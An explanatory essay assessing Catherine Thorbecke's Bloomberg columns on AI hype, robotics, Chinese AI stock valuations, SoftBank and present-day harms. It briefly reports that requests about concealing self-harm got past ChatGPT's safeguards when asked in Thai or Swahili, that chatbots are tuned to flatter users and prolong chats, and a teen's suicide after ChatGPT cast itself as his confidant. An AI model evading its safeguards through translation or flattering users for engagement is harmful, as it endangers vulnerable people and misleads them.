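# Catherine Thorbecke on AI hype, the AI bubble and present-day harms

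## Her columns and her objection to AI hype

Catherine Thorbecke is a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion who writes about technology in Asia. Bloomberg hired her in June 2024 for a post in Tokyo, as Roush (2024) reported in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*. She came from CNN Business, where she wrote about how technology affects society and culture. Before that she spent more than six years at ABC News, where she last ran the network's digital coverage of business and technology. Her columns typically run well under a thousand words and argue one point, mostly using other people's research. Newspapers and websites in several countries reprint them, sometimes under different headlines. The reprints often end with a notice that the views are hers and may differ from those of Bloomberg's editorial board and owners.

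In much of her writing about AI, she argues against AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can do or will soon do that go beyond the evidence, usually made by people with something to sell. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief, Coyne (2026) links such claims to the uncertainty around any new technology and includes among them both predictions of human extinction and promises to cure cancer.

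Thorbecke has three separate complaints about AI hype. The first is that companies overstate what their products can already do, which anyone can check by trying them. The second is that governments, afraid of missing out, write policy as though the sales pitch were true. The third is that executives make promises about what AI will do later. SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, is one of her recurring examples. Nobody can test these promises in advance, so she has to argue from track records and the remaining obstacles.

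### Languages with too little text

Thorbecke's complaint about AI's present abilities is clearest in her 2025 column *Dying languages won't be saved by AI*, where she disputes the idea that AI can rescue the roughly 40% of the world's languages that the United Nations thinks may disappear. She objects that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it in English. Dying languages tend to be what researchers call "low-resource", meaning that little digital text exists in them, so the models are weakest in the languages they are supposed to save.

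Her main evidence is *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It found that most major LLMs underperform in languages other than English, especially low-resource ones, and attributed this to a shortage of data and the poor or unrepresentative quality of much of what exists. Thorbecke adds examples of poor data, such as religious texts and bad machine translations of Wikipedia articles. She also cites the Stanford team's figure that fewer than 5% of roughly 7,000 languages have a meaningful presence online.

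Models often need more tokens (the small units in which they process text) to answer the same request in a language other than English, so speakers can pay more for a worse service. Safeguards can also be weaker in other languages. In one experiment she cites, academics asked ChatGPT a question about concealing self-harm, using four languages. The English and Chinese versions quickly triggered the safety mechanisms, while the Thai and Swahili versions tended to produce unsafe answers. This gap also endangers people who speak only English, because anyone can translate a forbidden request.

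Her model for doing better is Te Hiku Media, a Maori-language broadcaster in New Zealand. It built its own database with elders, native speakers and learners, and wrote a licence that keeps the data under the community's control.

She names no company that made the claim she set out to debunk and quotes no statement of it, so it is hard to tell how inflated the claim was. Some chatbot makers did have the ambition. The Dial's earlier essay *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024) describes them turning to thousands of other languages after covering about a hundred major ones. Her closing charge is also stronger than her evidence. She writes that without community-led work AI companies are "helping bury" dying languages, on the theory that a language missing from machines declines faster. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues find that the share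 of people who use AI is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages, after allowing for economic and demographic differences. That supports her worry about exclusion, but it is not evidence about whether a language loses speakers.

Later research mostly supports her central point. In Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* (2026), an overlapping team reported that more than 6,000 languages still lack support on mainstream devices and software, so the shortage begins with keyboards and fonts, well before anyone collects training data. The team thought AI could speed up much of the work, for instance by transcribing speech or reading scanned pages, but concluded that it cannot do the work alone and that the communities should lead. Thorbecke's headline is a little too categorical for that finding, but her column is more qualified. She mentions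 researchers in Jakarta who got promising results with a Meta speech-recognition model on Orang Rimba, an indigenous Indonesian language, but then ran short of data.

### Classrooms and prisons

Thorbecke's 2026 column *AI should be taught in prisons, not primary schools* is about school policy driven by fear of missing out. She was responding to Singapore's education minister, who had said that pupils would be introduced to AI from the fourth year of primary school, under supervision and with "low exposure". Schools in Beijing were already offering AI courses to primary and secondary pupils. She attributes the rush to policymakers who fear being left behind, companies that see a captive market, and parents who are anxious about their children's future work. To show how lucrative the parents' anxiety can be, she cites a Stanford study which found that Chinese households spent on average more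 than 17% of their annual income on education before the government's 2021 crackdown on private tutoring.

The column's main argument is that AI is sold as a convenience, but learning takes work. If the work produces the learning, a tool that removes the work also removes the learning, even when short-term marks go up. Thorbecke cites a study in which people who had used ChatGPT to learn something scored significantly lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had used traditional methods. She also points to South Korea, which rolled back an AI learning plan four months after it began, amid a backlash from teachers, parents and students.

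This argument is persuasive about some classroom uses and much less so about others. A child who lets a chatbot write an essay skips the effort, but one who spends a supervised hour learning how chatbots work and where they go wrong is not obviously skipping anything, and "low exposure" in Singapore might mean something like that. Thorbecke doesn't distinguish between these uses, and the retention study only covers ChatGPT as a study aid. She also asserts, without naming a study, that Generation Z is the first generation to be less cognitively capable than the one before. She is more convincing when she makes the more modest point that nobody knows the long-term effect on young children, and that the money might do more good if schools spent it on hiring teachers.

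Thorbecke does not object to teaching AI as such. Her alternative is Singapore's plan to teach AI literacy to elderly prison inmates, which she supports because the students are adults and the aim is practical, to help them find work and rejoin society. The supporting evidence is thin, since it consists of one small American study that linked wider access to digital education in prison with less reoffending. The study shows only a correlation, and it covers digital courses in general. Progress in AI does not weaken the column's argument and if anything strengthens it, because a better chatbot can do more of a pupil's work.

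### What impresses her

In December 2024 The Japan Times (2024) ran her column on ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, which lets users talk with the program aloud. She called it her first true "wow" moment of the AI boom, nearly two years in. Until then she had often seen "more hype than substance", and had still found it glaringly obvious when she was dealing with a computer. The program now switched between languages in live speech with few mistakes. She found this both impressive and unsettling, as the headline, *ChatGPT is now a creepy cultural chameleon*, suggests. The paper's summary mentions 50 languages, which is under 1% of the world's total, so her admiration in 2024 is broadly consistent with her complaint about dying languages a year later. Voice products have since improved. In July 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler found a newer mode, GPT-Live, far more natural, and warned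 that people more readily believe something when they hear it from a confident voice.

Thorbecke has written other columns in this vein. In one of her first for Bloomberg, which The Japan Times carried in June 2024, she presented the Japanese start-up Sakana AI as a lesson for Silicon Valley. In February 2026 she argued, in a column that NDTV reprinted, that Chinese AI video had become good enough to make money. And in March 2025 she wrote in The Japan Times that Japan "urgently needs an AI vibe shift", given that only 9% of its consumers had used generative AI. That column is in tension with her later one on schools, in which she blames ministers for the same urgency about falling behind. The two are probably consistent because she wants adults to take up the technology and children to wait.

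### Words, hands and the record of 2026

Thorbecke makes her fullest argument about what AI is promised to do in the future in an October 2026 column, *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language* (Thorbecke, 2026). She grants at the start that LLMs have proved "far more grounded than critics expected". A computer cannot dip its toes in the sea, but it can find enough patterns in human writing to imitate an understanding of how that feels. She has doubts about what comes next, "physical AI", meaning robots that act in the everyday world. Nvidia's chief executive and China's president both promote it, and Morgan Stanley forecasts a $5 trillion market for humanoid robots by 2050.

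People in AI debates cite Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that language is the best route to intelligence. Thorbecke points to Keller's own account, in which she felt water running over her hand as her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" on her palm, and so connected the word to a sensation. A machine trained on every sentence about shoelaces has only the words. Junghee Ryu, who runs the robotics start-up RLWRLD, says that hands and brains have to develop together, and that LLMs are good at planning but cannot do any job that needs dexterity. Ryu thinks this should temper recent claims that companies have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human work.

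The Keller story is a weak argument. It shows that touch helped one person learn language, but Keller also reached full human intelligence without sight or hearing, which is at least as much evidence for the power of words as against it. Ryu also sells AI models for robot hands. If hype usually comes from people with something to sell, the claim that hands are the missing piece deserves as much suspicion as the claim that bigger language models are enough.

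She has better evidence in a long-running survey of AI researchers. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry better than people by about 2022, and to assemble any Lego set better by 2025. By the 2024 edition those dates had slipped to 2030 and 2031. She also cites the gap between laboratory and home in Stanford's annual AI Index. The index's chapter *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a set of simulated handling exercises, and at only 12% of "real household tasks". The word "real" is misleading, and Thorbecke correctly writes "simulated households" instead. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to a benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K, and Myers explains in *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* that the contest built on it takes place in a high-fidelity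 simulation.

On 17 September 2026, a month before her column, the American company Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the model that drives its humanoid robots, in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) gives the success rate as 56%, against 9% for a version that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活*, reports 237 successes in 420 blind-scored trials and adds that success rose predictably with more data, much as it does for language models. These results bear on a 2025 poll she cites in support, in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches"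 would produce AGI. Text may well be limited as a source for learning movement, but the method of learning from ever more data seems to carry over to other material.

Her emphasis on touch has held up less well. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done 11 of them, including spreading peanut butter and turning a key. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that these robots have no force sensing and instead estimate pressure from wrist-camera images of how things bend and squash. He adds that their models are first trained on text and images, so they already contain some information about what a teapot is before anyone shows the robots how to lift one.

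In a more direct use of a language model, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid robot with ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With no extra training, the robot tidied a kitchen it hadn't seen before and fetched medicine that was out of view when requested. This supports Ryu's remark that such models plan well. It also makes Thorbecke's paraphrase of him, "useless across vast swaths of the labor market", look less convincing, because a model that can plan becomes useful once someone else supplies the physical skills.

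Her doubt about whether robots are dependable still holds. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the field task by task in early 2026 and found that most handling work was still confined to the laboratory, mainly because robots rarely cope with unfamiliar objects and rooms. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on Holson's challenges and took around five times as long as a person to turn the key. Reliability can be much higher where a company controls the setting. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes one such system, announced in April. Homes are more difficult, and Figure's robots failed in nearly half their trials. Epoch AI estimates that to open a large consumer market, a robot would need to fold laundry and clean with better than 90% reliability, at a price of around $20,000.

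Her warning that the "illusion of capability" in Chinese humanoids breaks down outside demonstrations is also well supported. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that served breakfast in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment. The first 100 of these machines have since gone into household testing, which will be much more informative.

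It is unclear how long the doubt will last. The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes well beyond Thorbecke and calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work for less money within decades. But the survey Thorbecke relies on stops in 2024, and Holson, who used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, now says at least six.

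## The investment rush and the question of a bubble

In a bubble, investors push share prices or spending far above what future earnings can justify, and prices fall sharply when buyers lose faith. People often confuse a bubble with a price war, in which rivals undercut each other until nobody earns much, or with a shake-out, in which weak firms close or merge while the technology keeps spreading. A price war can ruin profits in an industry whose shares were never expensive, and a bubble can burst among companies that face little competition. The evidence for a bubble is in valuations, for a price war in prices and profit margins, and for a shake-out in closures.

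Even financial writers use the word "bubble" loosely. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) described technology investors who separate a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one. Thornhill thought AI was probably both.

Thorbecke predicts a price war that ends in a shake-out. In her columns on Chinese AI from June 2025, July 2025 and February 2026, the word "bubble" appears only once, in a remark about bubble tea. No headline on her columns in The Japan Times between August 2024 and September 2025 describes AI as a bubble. So she deserves neither credit for forecasting the 2026 fall in Chinese AI shares nor blame for predicting an American crash that hasn't happened.

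### Many chatbots and few paying customers

Thorbecke makes her main argument in a June 2025 column that the Taipei Times reprinted. She sees a pattern throughout Chinese technology in which any new craze draws in scores of rivals, who cut their prices or charge nothing to win users. But few Chinese consumers will pay for a chatbot, so the extra users bring in little money. Official support and hype keep the competition going for a time, and then many of the firms fail. She writes that food delivery and electric cars had already followed this pattern, and she thinks Chinese AI firms may be a bigger danger to each other than Washington's limits on chip sales are.

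To show how crowded the market is, Thorbecke cites an analysis of government data that counted more than 3,700 registered generative AI tools in April 2025. Regulators were approving another 250 to 300 each month. At that rate, the total would double in 12 to 15 months if none closed. These figures are for products, and one company can register several.

Thorbecke's revenue figures come from Bloomberg Intelligence. In the year to May 2025, China's ten leading chatbots together took in US$1 million through Apple's iOS app store, while ChatGPT alone took in US$669 million. More than half of the Chinese total came from Baidu's Ernie Bot, which stopped charging consumers in March 2025.

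The comparison exaggerates the gap in the companies' total income because it leaves out Android phones, websites and contracts with businesses. Some of these firms depend heavily on business contracts. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) reports that Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, earned 85% of its revenue by installing its models on corporate customers' own computers, at a margin of 59%. The app-store figures are good evidence for Thorbecke's claim that Chinese consumers don't pay for chatbots, but they are poor evidence that businesses don't pay either.

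Thorbecke ends the column with a joke about a former official's prediction of more than 100 breakthroughs like that of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap reasoning model startled Silicon Valley in January 2025. She wrote that China seemed just as likely to produce "at least a hundred zombie chatbots". That forecast is very mild, since a hundred failures would be less than 3% of the tools already on the register.

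Her July 2025 column from Shanghai's World AI Conference, *China’s AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies*, helps explain why prices fall so quickly. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. After the start-up Moonshot released one that was unusually good at coding, Alibaba improved its own model's coding skills in about a week. A firm can hardly charge much for a lead that lasts only a week. State media at the conference counted 1,500 large models and more than 5,000 AI companies, and Thorbecke expected not all of the companies to survive "the next five or 10 years".

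*China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*, which Thorbecke published in October 2025, applied the term involution, or *neijuan*, to China's AI industry. It means competition so fierce that everyone spends more effort and money and nobody gains. Young Chinese people first used the word to describe their own working lives. Involution later became a policy problem for President Xi Jinping, who has questioned whether every province needs to develop AI. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, told Thorbecke that deep discounts were "part of a process" and that prices would eventually return to a more reasonable level, but he conceded that giving models away cannot sustain a company. Thorbecke concluded that this strategy made "an eventual, painful shakeout inevitable", though consolidation still seemed far off.

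This is a safe prediction, because an industry with thousands of firms and low barriers to entry nearly always loses many of them. It will also be hard to prove wrong before the mid-2030s, because it allows up to ten years. More interestingly, she thinks the waste may prove worthwhile. She writes that competition at home has done more for Chinese AI than industrial policy, and in July she judged China's approach more strategic in the long run than Washington's. An expert quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI involution* similarly says that China probably doesn't need so many language models, but that whoever survives could be a very strong competitor abroad.

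Officials in Beijing were more willing than Thorbecke to use the word "bubble". In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned that one might be forming in humanoid robots. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern.

### The product that earned money

By February 2026 Thorbecke had found a Chinese AI product that people would pay for. Her column on AI video, reprinted in The Star as *Chinese AI videos used to look fake. Now they look like money* (2026), is about Kling, a video generator from the short-video company Kuaishou. Kling's revenue for December 2025, multiplied by twelve, came to US$240 million, more than double what Zhipu earned in all of 2025.

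Thorbecke attributes Kling's success to focus. Kuaishou used the video it already had to make one specific product, rather than rushing to build another general-purpose model. It sold that product to customers with budgets, and professional and corporate clients supplied 70% of the revenue. Only 29% of the previous year's revenue came from China, compared with 26% from the United States. This fits her earlier complaint about Chinese consumers, because Kling did well largely by selling outside China.

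Thorbecke is cautious about how long this will last. Nearly every big Chinese rival has a video generator too, and one of them already ranked above Kling at turning text into video. Kuaishou had also just sold bonds to help pay for its AI work, and Thorbecke gives no profit figure. She concludes more generally that money is starting to appear in products built on AI models, not in the models themselves. This was a reasonable reading of China in early 2026, though stock market investors were about to take the opposite view.

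### Chinese AI shares in 2026

Investors knew a price war was possible when they bought shares in Zhipu and its Shanghai rival MiniMax, which began trading in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Zhipu's chairman expected Chinese companies' low prices to force American ones into a price war, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). Zhipu was selling a coding assistant for 20 yuan (about US$3) a month, a fraction of what its American competitor Anthropic charged, according to the South China Morning Post's *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*.

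Lee reports in *From scarcity to execution* that Zhipu's shares touched HK$1,993 on 29 May, more than 17 times their listing price. The company was then worth about US$112 billion, over 1,000 times its 2025 revenue of US$107 million, and it had lost more than four yuan for every yuan of revenue. Two weeks later, Zhipu's shares had fallen by 45% and MiniMax's by 53%.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
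| 2025 revenue | 724 million yuan | 543 million yuan |
| Revenue growth in 2025 | 132% | 159% |
| 2025 loss | 3.18 billion yuan (adjusted) | 1.75 billion yuan (net) |
| Share price, 29 May 2026 | HK$1,993 (day's high) | HK$840 (close) |
| Share price, 12 June 2026 | HK$1,097 | HK$396 |

Thorbecke's argument explains some of this. Lee thinks investors had begun to recalculate how much time and capital the two companies would need before they could make money, a problem Thorbecke's columns had dwelt on for a year. But Lee also gives causes unrelated to price-cutting. Early investors would become free to sell in July, and the number of Zhipu shares available to trade would roughly triple. The shares had also been expensive partly because so few makers of language models were publicly traded anywhere.

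Even after the fall, the shares were expensive. Zhipu still traded at more than nine times its listing price and over 500 times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax had planned to sell its shares at HK$165, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top in Sign of China AI Fervor* (2026), so investors who bought at that price had still more than doubled their money. The fall was a sharp correction of an extreme price, but neither company was failing. Both were growing fast and preparing to raise more money in mainland China.

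The larger fall came in Shanghai, where the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and semiconductor companies, had dropped 40% in less than four months by late October, losing about US$480 billion in value. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) found no single trigger. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. Two makers of optical parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, lost roughly 60%, partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban. Shares in the robot maker Unitree halved within about three months of its listing.

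Thorbecke had raised few of these causes. She had written about chatbot makers undercutting each other, but the companies that fell in Shanghai mostly make chips, robots and components. She had also suggested that rivals might be a bigger danger than "external factors", but foreign bans plainly helped to frighten investors. The index fell by 40%, while its price-to-earnings ratio, based on the past year's earnings, fell by about 60%, from nearly 250 to about 100. If the two peaks roughly coincided, earnings per share rose by about half during the slide. One would expect a price war to reduce profits, so the valuations also fit better with investors no longer overpaying.

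Her explanation may still apply to hardware. One fund manager told Reuters, which wrote the Straits Times article, that chipmakers and AI suppliers would "eventually end up in a price war" like every other Chinese manufacturer. Schwartz (2026), in *Why China's AI bubble is bursting*, relays a Financial Times analysis closer to hers, that open-weight models have produced intense price competition and that it is doubtful whether the revenue can pay for ever more powerful models. So price competition is one credible cause of the slump among several, and it probably explains the doubts about Zhipu better than the losses at Innolight.

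China has therefore had something very like a burst bubble, which Thorbecke did not predict. The shake-out she predicted has not happened yet. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) thought the downturn would not necessarily harm the country's broader AI ambitions. It could still bring the shake-out closer, because weak companies find it harder to raise money in a fallen market.

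### What American customers pay

Anthropic's revenue complicates Thorbecke's view that money comes from products and not from the models underneath. The American company, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That was about 160 times what Zhipu earned in all of 2025. Much of the industry's growth has come from businesses that pay for coding tools, so Thorbecke was right about Kling's advantage in selling to clients with budgets. But Anthropic, the American company that profited most from such clients, also built the underlying model.

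Growth like this shows that demand for AI is real, but it does not rule out a bubble, because a fast-growing company can still be overpriced. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which is expensive but far below Zhipu's multiple in May. Nvidia, which sells the chips, traded in October at only about 18 times its expected earnings, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*. Gary Gensler, a former head of the American securities regulator, nonetheless says that "it's already a bubble", and points to spending on AI infrastructure that some estimate at up to $800 billion a year.

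The price competition Thorbecke described in China has begun to reach these companies. Landymore writes that many corporate customers, alarmed by their bills, have capped their spending or now use cheaper Chinese models for some of the work. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and it made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Even so, at 47% a quarter, it would more than quadruple in a year. Its bigger risk is the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

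### Masayoshi Son's wager

Son's company, SoftBank, is a Japanese technology investor with an enormous stake in OpenAI. Thorbecke has written at least two columns about him, both more about his judgement than the price of AI shares. In November 2024 The Japan Times published *Masayoshi Son is trying to make up for past mistakes*. The mistakes included investing in WeWork, an office-sharing company whose bankruptcy cost SoftBank billions, and selling a large holding in Nvidia before it became one of the world's most valuable companies. Son had declared that AI was what he was "born to do" and that everything before it was a warm-up.

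Thorbecke wrote about Masayoshi Son again in June 2025, when he proposed a $1 trillion complex in the Arizona desert to manufacture robots with AI. In *The magical thinking of Masa Son* (The Japan Times, 2025), she called it perhaps his most audacious pitch yet and said it was hard to know how much of it was "just magical thinking". She also thought China was more likely to lead in such robots.

Son's record gives some reason for caution, but it shows erratic timing rather than a constant tendency to overpay. He stayed too long with WeWork and sold Nvidia too early. In 2025 he sold SoftBank's Nvidia shares again, this time to pay for other AI investments.

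Shuli Ren, another Bloomberg columnist, gave a harsher warning. In *Masayoshi Son is going big on OpenAI*, Ren (2025) argued that OpenAI owed hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade while its subscribers could cancel at any time. She warned that the company would run short of cash if investors stopped supplying money. Ren thus explained how a crash could happen, which Thorbecke does not do in her columns on Son.

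Son responded to such doubts in July 2026, though not to Thorbecke in particular. "To ask whether AI is a bubble is a foolish question," he told executives in Tokyo, according to *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’* (Ono, 2026). He compared the doubters to people who had questioned cars and planes, and said AI would transform life "in a way that generates profits". He estimated that the world would need to invest almost $5 trillion in AI every year, about six times the high estimate of current infrastructure spending.

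SoftBank's own profits are weaker support for him than they appear. They rose nearly fivefold, to 5 trillion yen (about $32 billion), in the year to March 2026. But the jump in the final quarter came from an increase in the estimated value of SoftBank's OpenAI stake, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps After Emboldened Son Bets More on OpenAI* (2026), which adds that OpenAI was reportedly behind its highest internal targets. That gain cannot show that AI companies are worth their price, because it is itself a rise in price.

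Son's comparison with cars and planes also doesn't address the question investors were asking, because a technology can change the world and still ruin the people who paid too much for it. The Next Web (2026) puts SoftBank's total bet on OpenAI at roughly $64.6 billion and reports that the company last topped the Japanese stock market in February 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom. Within a year its shares had lost about 90% of their value, even though the internet did go on to transform daily life.

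## The harms she puts first

A fall in AI shares mainly hurts people who chose to buy them. Thorbecke also writes about present-day harm, meaning damage that today's AI does to identifiable people. Her main cases are emotional reliance on chatbots, sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fake images of real people) and lost work. She has written most often about work, with at least three columns between March and June 2026. But she ranks reliance on chatbots most explicitly, saying it often worries her more than the thought of someone using one to build an atomic bomb.

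### Guidance from a seller

That remark comes from *Turning to AI for Companionship May Just Cost Society Its Soul* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column that The West Australian ran on 5 February 2026. Thorbecke begins by observing that people now ask chatbots the questions they used to ask friends, elders and clergy. She cites a 2025 Harvard Business Review study that found the top uses of generative AI were therapy or companionship, organising one's life and finding purpose. People in China ask DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Indians consult GitaGPT, a chatbot trained on the Bhagavad Gita, and an "AI Jesus" on the streaming site Twitch has more than 85,000 followers.

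She thinks the industry invited this reverence. Companies promise that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, will cure diseases, save the planet and make work optional. She also cites an old blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that successful founders are trying to create "something closer to a religion".

Developers tune chatbots to flatter users, Thorbecke writes, to keep them talking. This is engagement optimisation, which means designing a product to keep people using it whether or not that is good for them. "A prophet with a subscription model is just a salesperson," she concludes. Someone who thinks they have found a wise adviser is handing their judgement to a company that profits when they come back.

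Her own evidence for the hooks comes from a week of asking two chatbots about the roots of evil and how to keep hope alive amid suffering. DeepSeek mostly gave her platitudes, but it often suggested she talk to real people. ChatGPT reliably ended its replies with an open-ended question, which she took as a device to prolong the chat. This evidence is anecdotal, with no count of the replies, and a closing question can also be a sensible way to find out what somebody needs. But if her experience was typical, it suggests that the hooks are a choice, because DeepSeek did without them.

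Her claim that people use chatbots mainly for companionship is doubtful. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports that only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, and a national survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for it at some time. Both figures can be right if many people do this occasionally. The paper also suggests that most people don't go looking for comfort. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is meant for, and gets a sympathetic reply. If that is how it usually happens, Thorbecke's worry applies to far more people than the followers of an AI Jesus.

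Shi and colleagues report the best test of that worry, an experiment that researchers ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to discuss impersonal ones, and some could talk about anything. At the start and the end, the researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences in the impersonal group hardly changed.

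These are sizeable shifts for five minutes a day, and they support Thorbecke's view that ordinary use can draw people away from one another. But they don't show that engagement optimisation is responsible. Shi and colleagues' figures compare topics of conversation, not more and less engaging versions of the chatbot, so a program that was merely patient and always available might have had the same effect. The participants also reported only a preference, and may not have confided any less in their friends. The model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

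Other research finds benefits that the column barely considers. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 adults who regularly used companion chatbots. Use did not directly predict loneliness. Personality, social networks and problematic use were more closely related to it. The researchers sorted users into seven types, some of whom gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. Only about 12% had first come for companionship, and many more were curious or wanted entertainment. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether the chatbots caused any of this. A 2025 study in China, described by Asia Times, found that frequent use reduced loneliness and improved well-being, and that it also increased dependence without canceling those benefits.

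Averages like these can hide catastrophic individual cases. Shi and colleagues recount US Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which had presented itself as his closest confidant. In her column, Thorbecke mentions "potentially dangerous consequences for vulnerable users" but describes no such case. Most of the column is about a vaguer loss, in which millions of people are "outsourcing meaning". It is hard to say who has suffered that harm or how to measure it.

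She proposes no rule in the column, though she reports Pope Leo XIV's call for regulation and praises researchers at Kyoto University for their caution. The researchers gave their BuddhaBot to monks in Bhutan and began a safety assessment before any wider release. China has since acted on the worry she describes. Rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 require companion services to detect emotional distress and limit excessive use, according to Xinhua (2026), and bar providers from designing a service to induce emotional dependence. But the rules exclude task-oriented uses such as work assistance. Just Security reports that China's three leading AI companies responded by removing custom personas and left their general assistants unchanged. If people mostly end up getting emotional support from AI while using it for something else, the rules will barely apply to much of that support.

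### Talking toys in Tokyo nursing homes

The case against engagement is weakest for people whom nobody visits. Thorbecke wrote *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* in April 2026 after a couple of days in Tokyo nursing homes, where she watched old people being handed baby-sized plush robots. Her first instinct was to recoil. Her grandfather, aged 97 and recently widowed, had been appalled when she showed him ChatGPT's voice mode. But she thought a toy that responds seemed better than a wall to stare at, since Japan is likely to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040 and even loving families cannot be there all day.

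She then asks whether the drive for engagement, which worries people when users are young, might be useful if it keeps lonely old people mentally active. Governments are already trying this. South Korean welfare programmes have distributed 14,000 Hyodol, plush devices that use ChatGPT to talk. China's draft companion rules encouraged services designed for elderly users, as Sixth Tone reported, even while limiting the industry as a whole.

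Thorbecke leaves this as a question and cites no study of whether the toys help. Her two columns are consistent if chatbots are judged by what they replace. In the February column, the chatbot replaced conversation with another person, while in the April column it filled time that would otherwise have been empty. But the same device can do both. A resident who comes to prefer the toy may ask less of her children, and they may feel less need to visit.

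She is more afraid that governments and companies will use robots to avoid treating care as essential work and paying for it properly. Japan has spent years and millions of dollars on eldercare robots, with mixed results. She saw Pepper, a humanoid that SoftBank has discontinued, lead an exercise class while a human handler did the same movements beside it. In his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the ethnographer James Wright found that such machines sometimes made more work for staff, although most of his fieldwork predates today's AI.

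Thorbecke also cites more recent research with more favourable results for robots. In a 2025 study of Japanese nursing homes, those that adopted robots had fewer staff quitting and tended to provide better care, perhaps because the machines freed people for work that needs "human touch, empathy and dexterity". This is evidence that robots can be compatible with good care. But she doesn't say which robots the study covered, and a machine that helps to lift a resident raises different questions from one that chats. She instead highlights that carers' pay in the research barely exceeded the minimum wage.

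Higher pay is a sensible answer to a labour shortage, but she does not estimate how many of the missing 570,000 workers it would attract. The robot budget could not fund it either, if "millions of dollars" is the right scale. Even $100 million a year would be only about $175 for each missing worker. So the danger she identifies is mostly political, because a government can announce robots while putting off the far larger cost of higher pay.

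### Deepfakes and the platforms

Sexual deepfakes fit the definition of present-day harm better than anything else she writes about, because each one has an identifiable victim. The Japan Times lists 20 of her columns from August 2024 to September 2025, but only one is about deepfakes.

That September 2024 column, *Outrage in S. Korea over deepfake porn crisis* (Thorbecke, 2024), which The Straits Times also ran, described a channel on the messaging app Telegram with more than 220,000 participants, where users could upload a photograph of a classmate or girlfriend and get an explicit image within seconds. Many of the victims were minors, and early data indicated that most of the suspects were teenagers too. According to *Digital Sex Crime, Online Misogyny, and Digital Feminism in South Korea* (Grabina, 2025), South Korean police recorded 297 deepfake sex crimes in the first seven months of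 2024, against 180 in all of 2023, which is nearly three times the previous year's pace. The count stops before the protests of late August, so the publicity around them cannot explain the rise.

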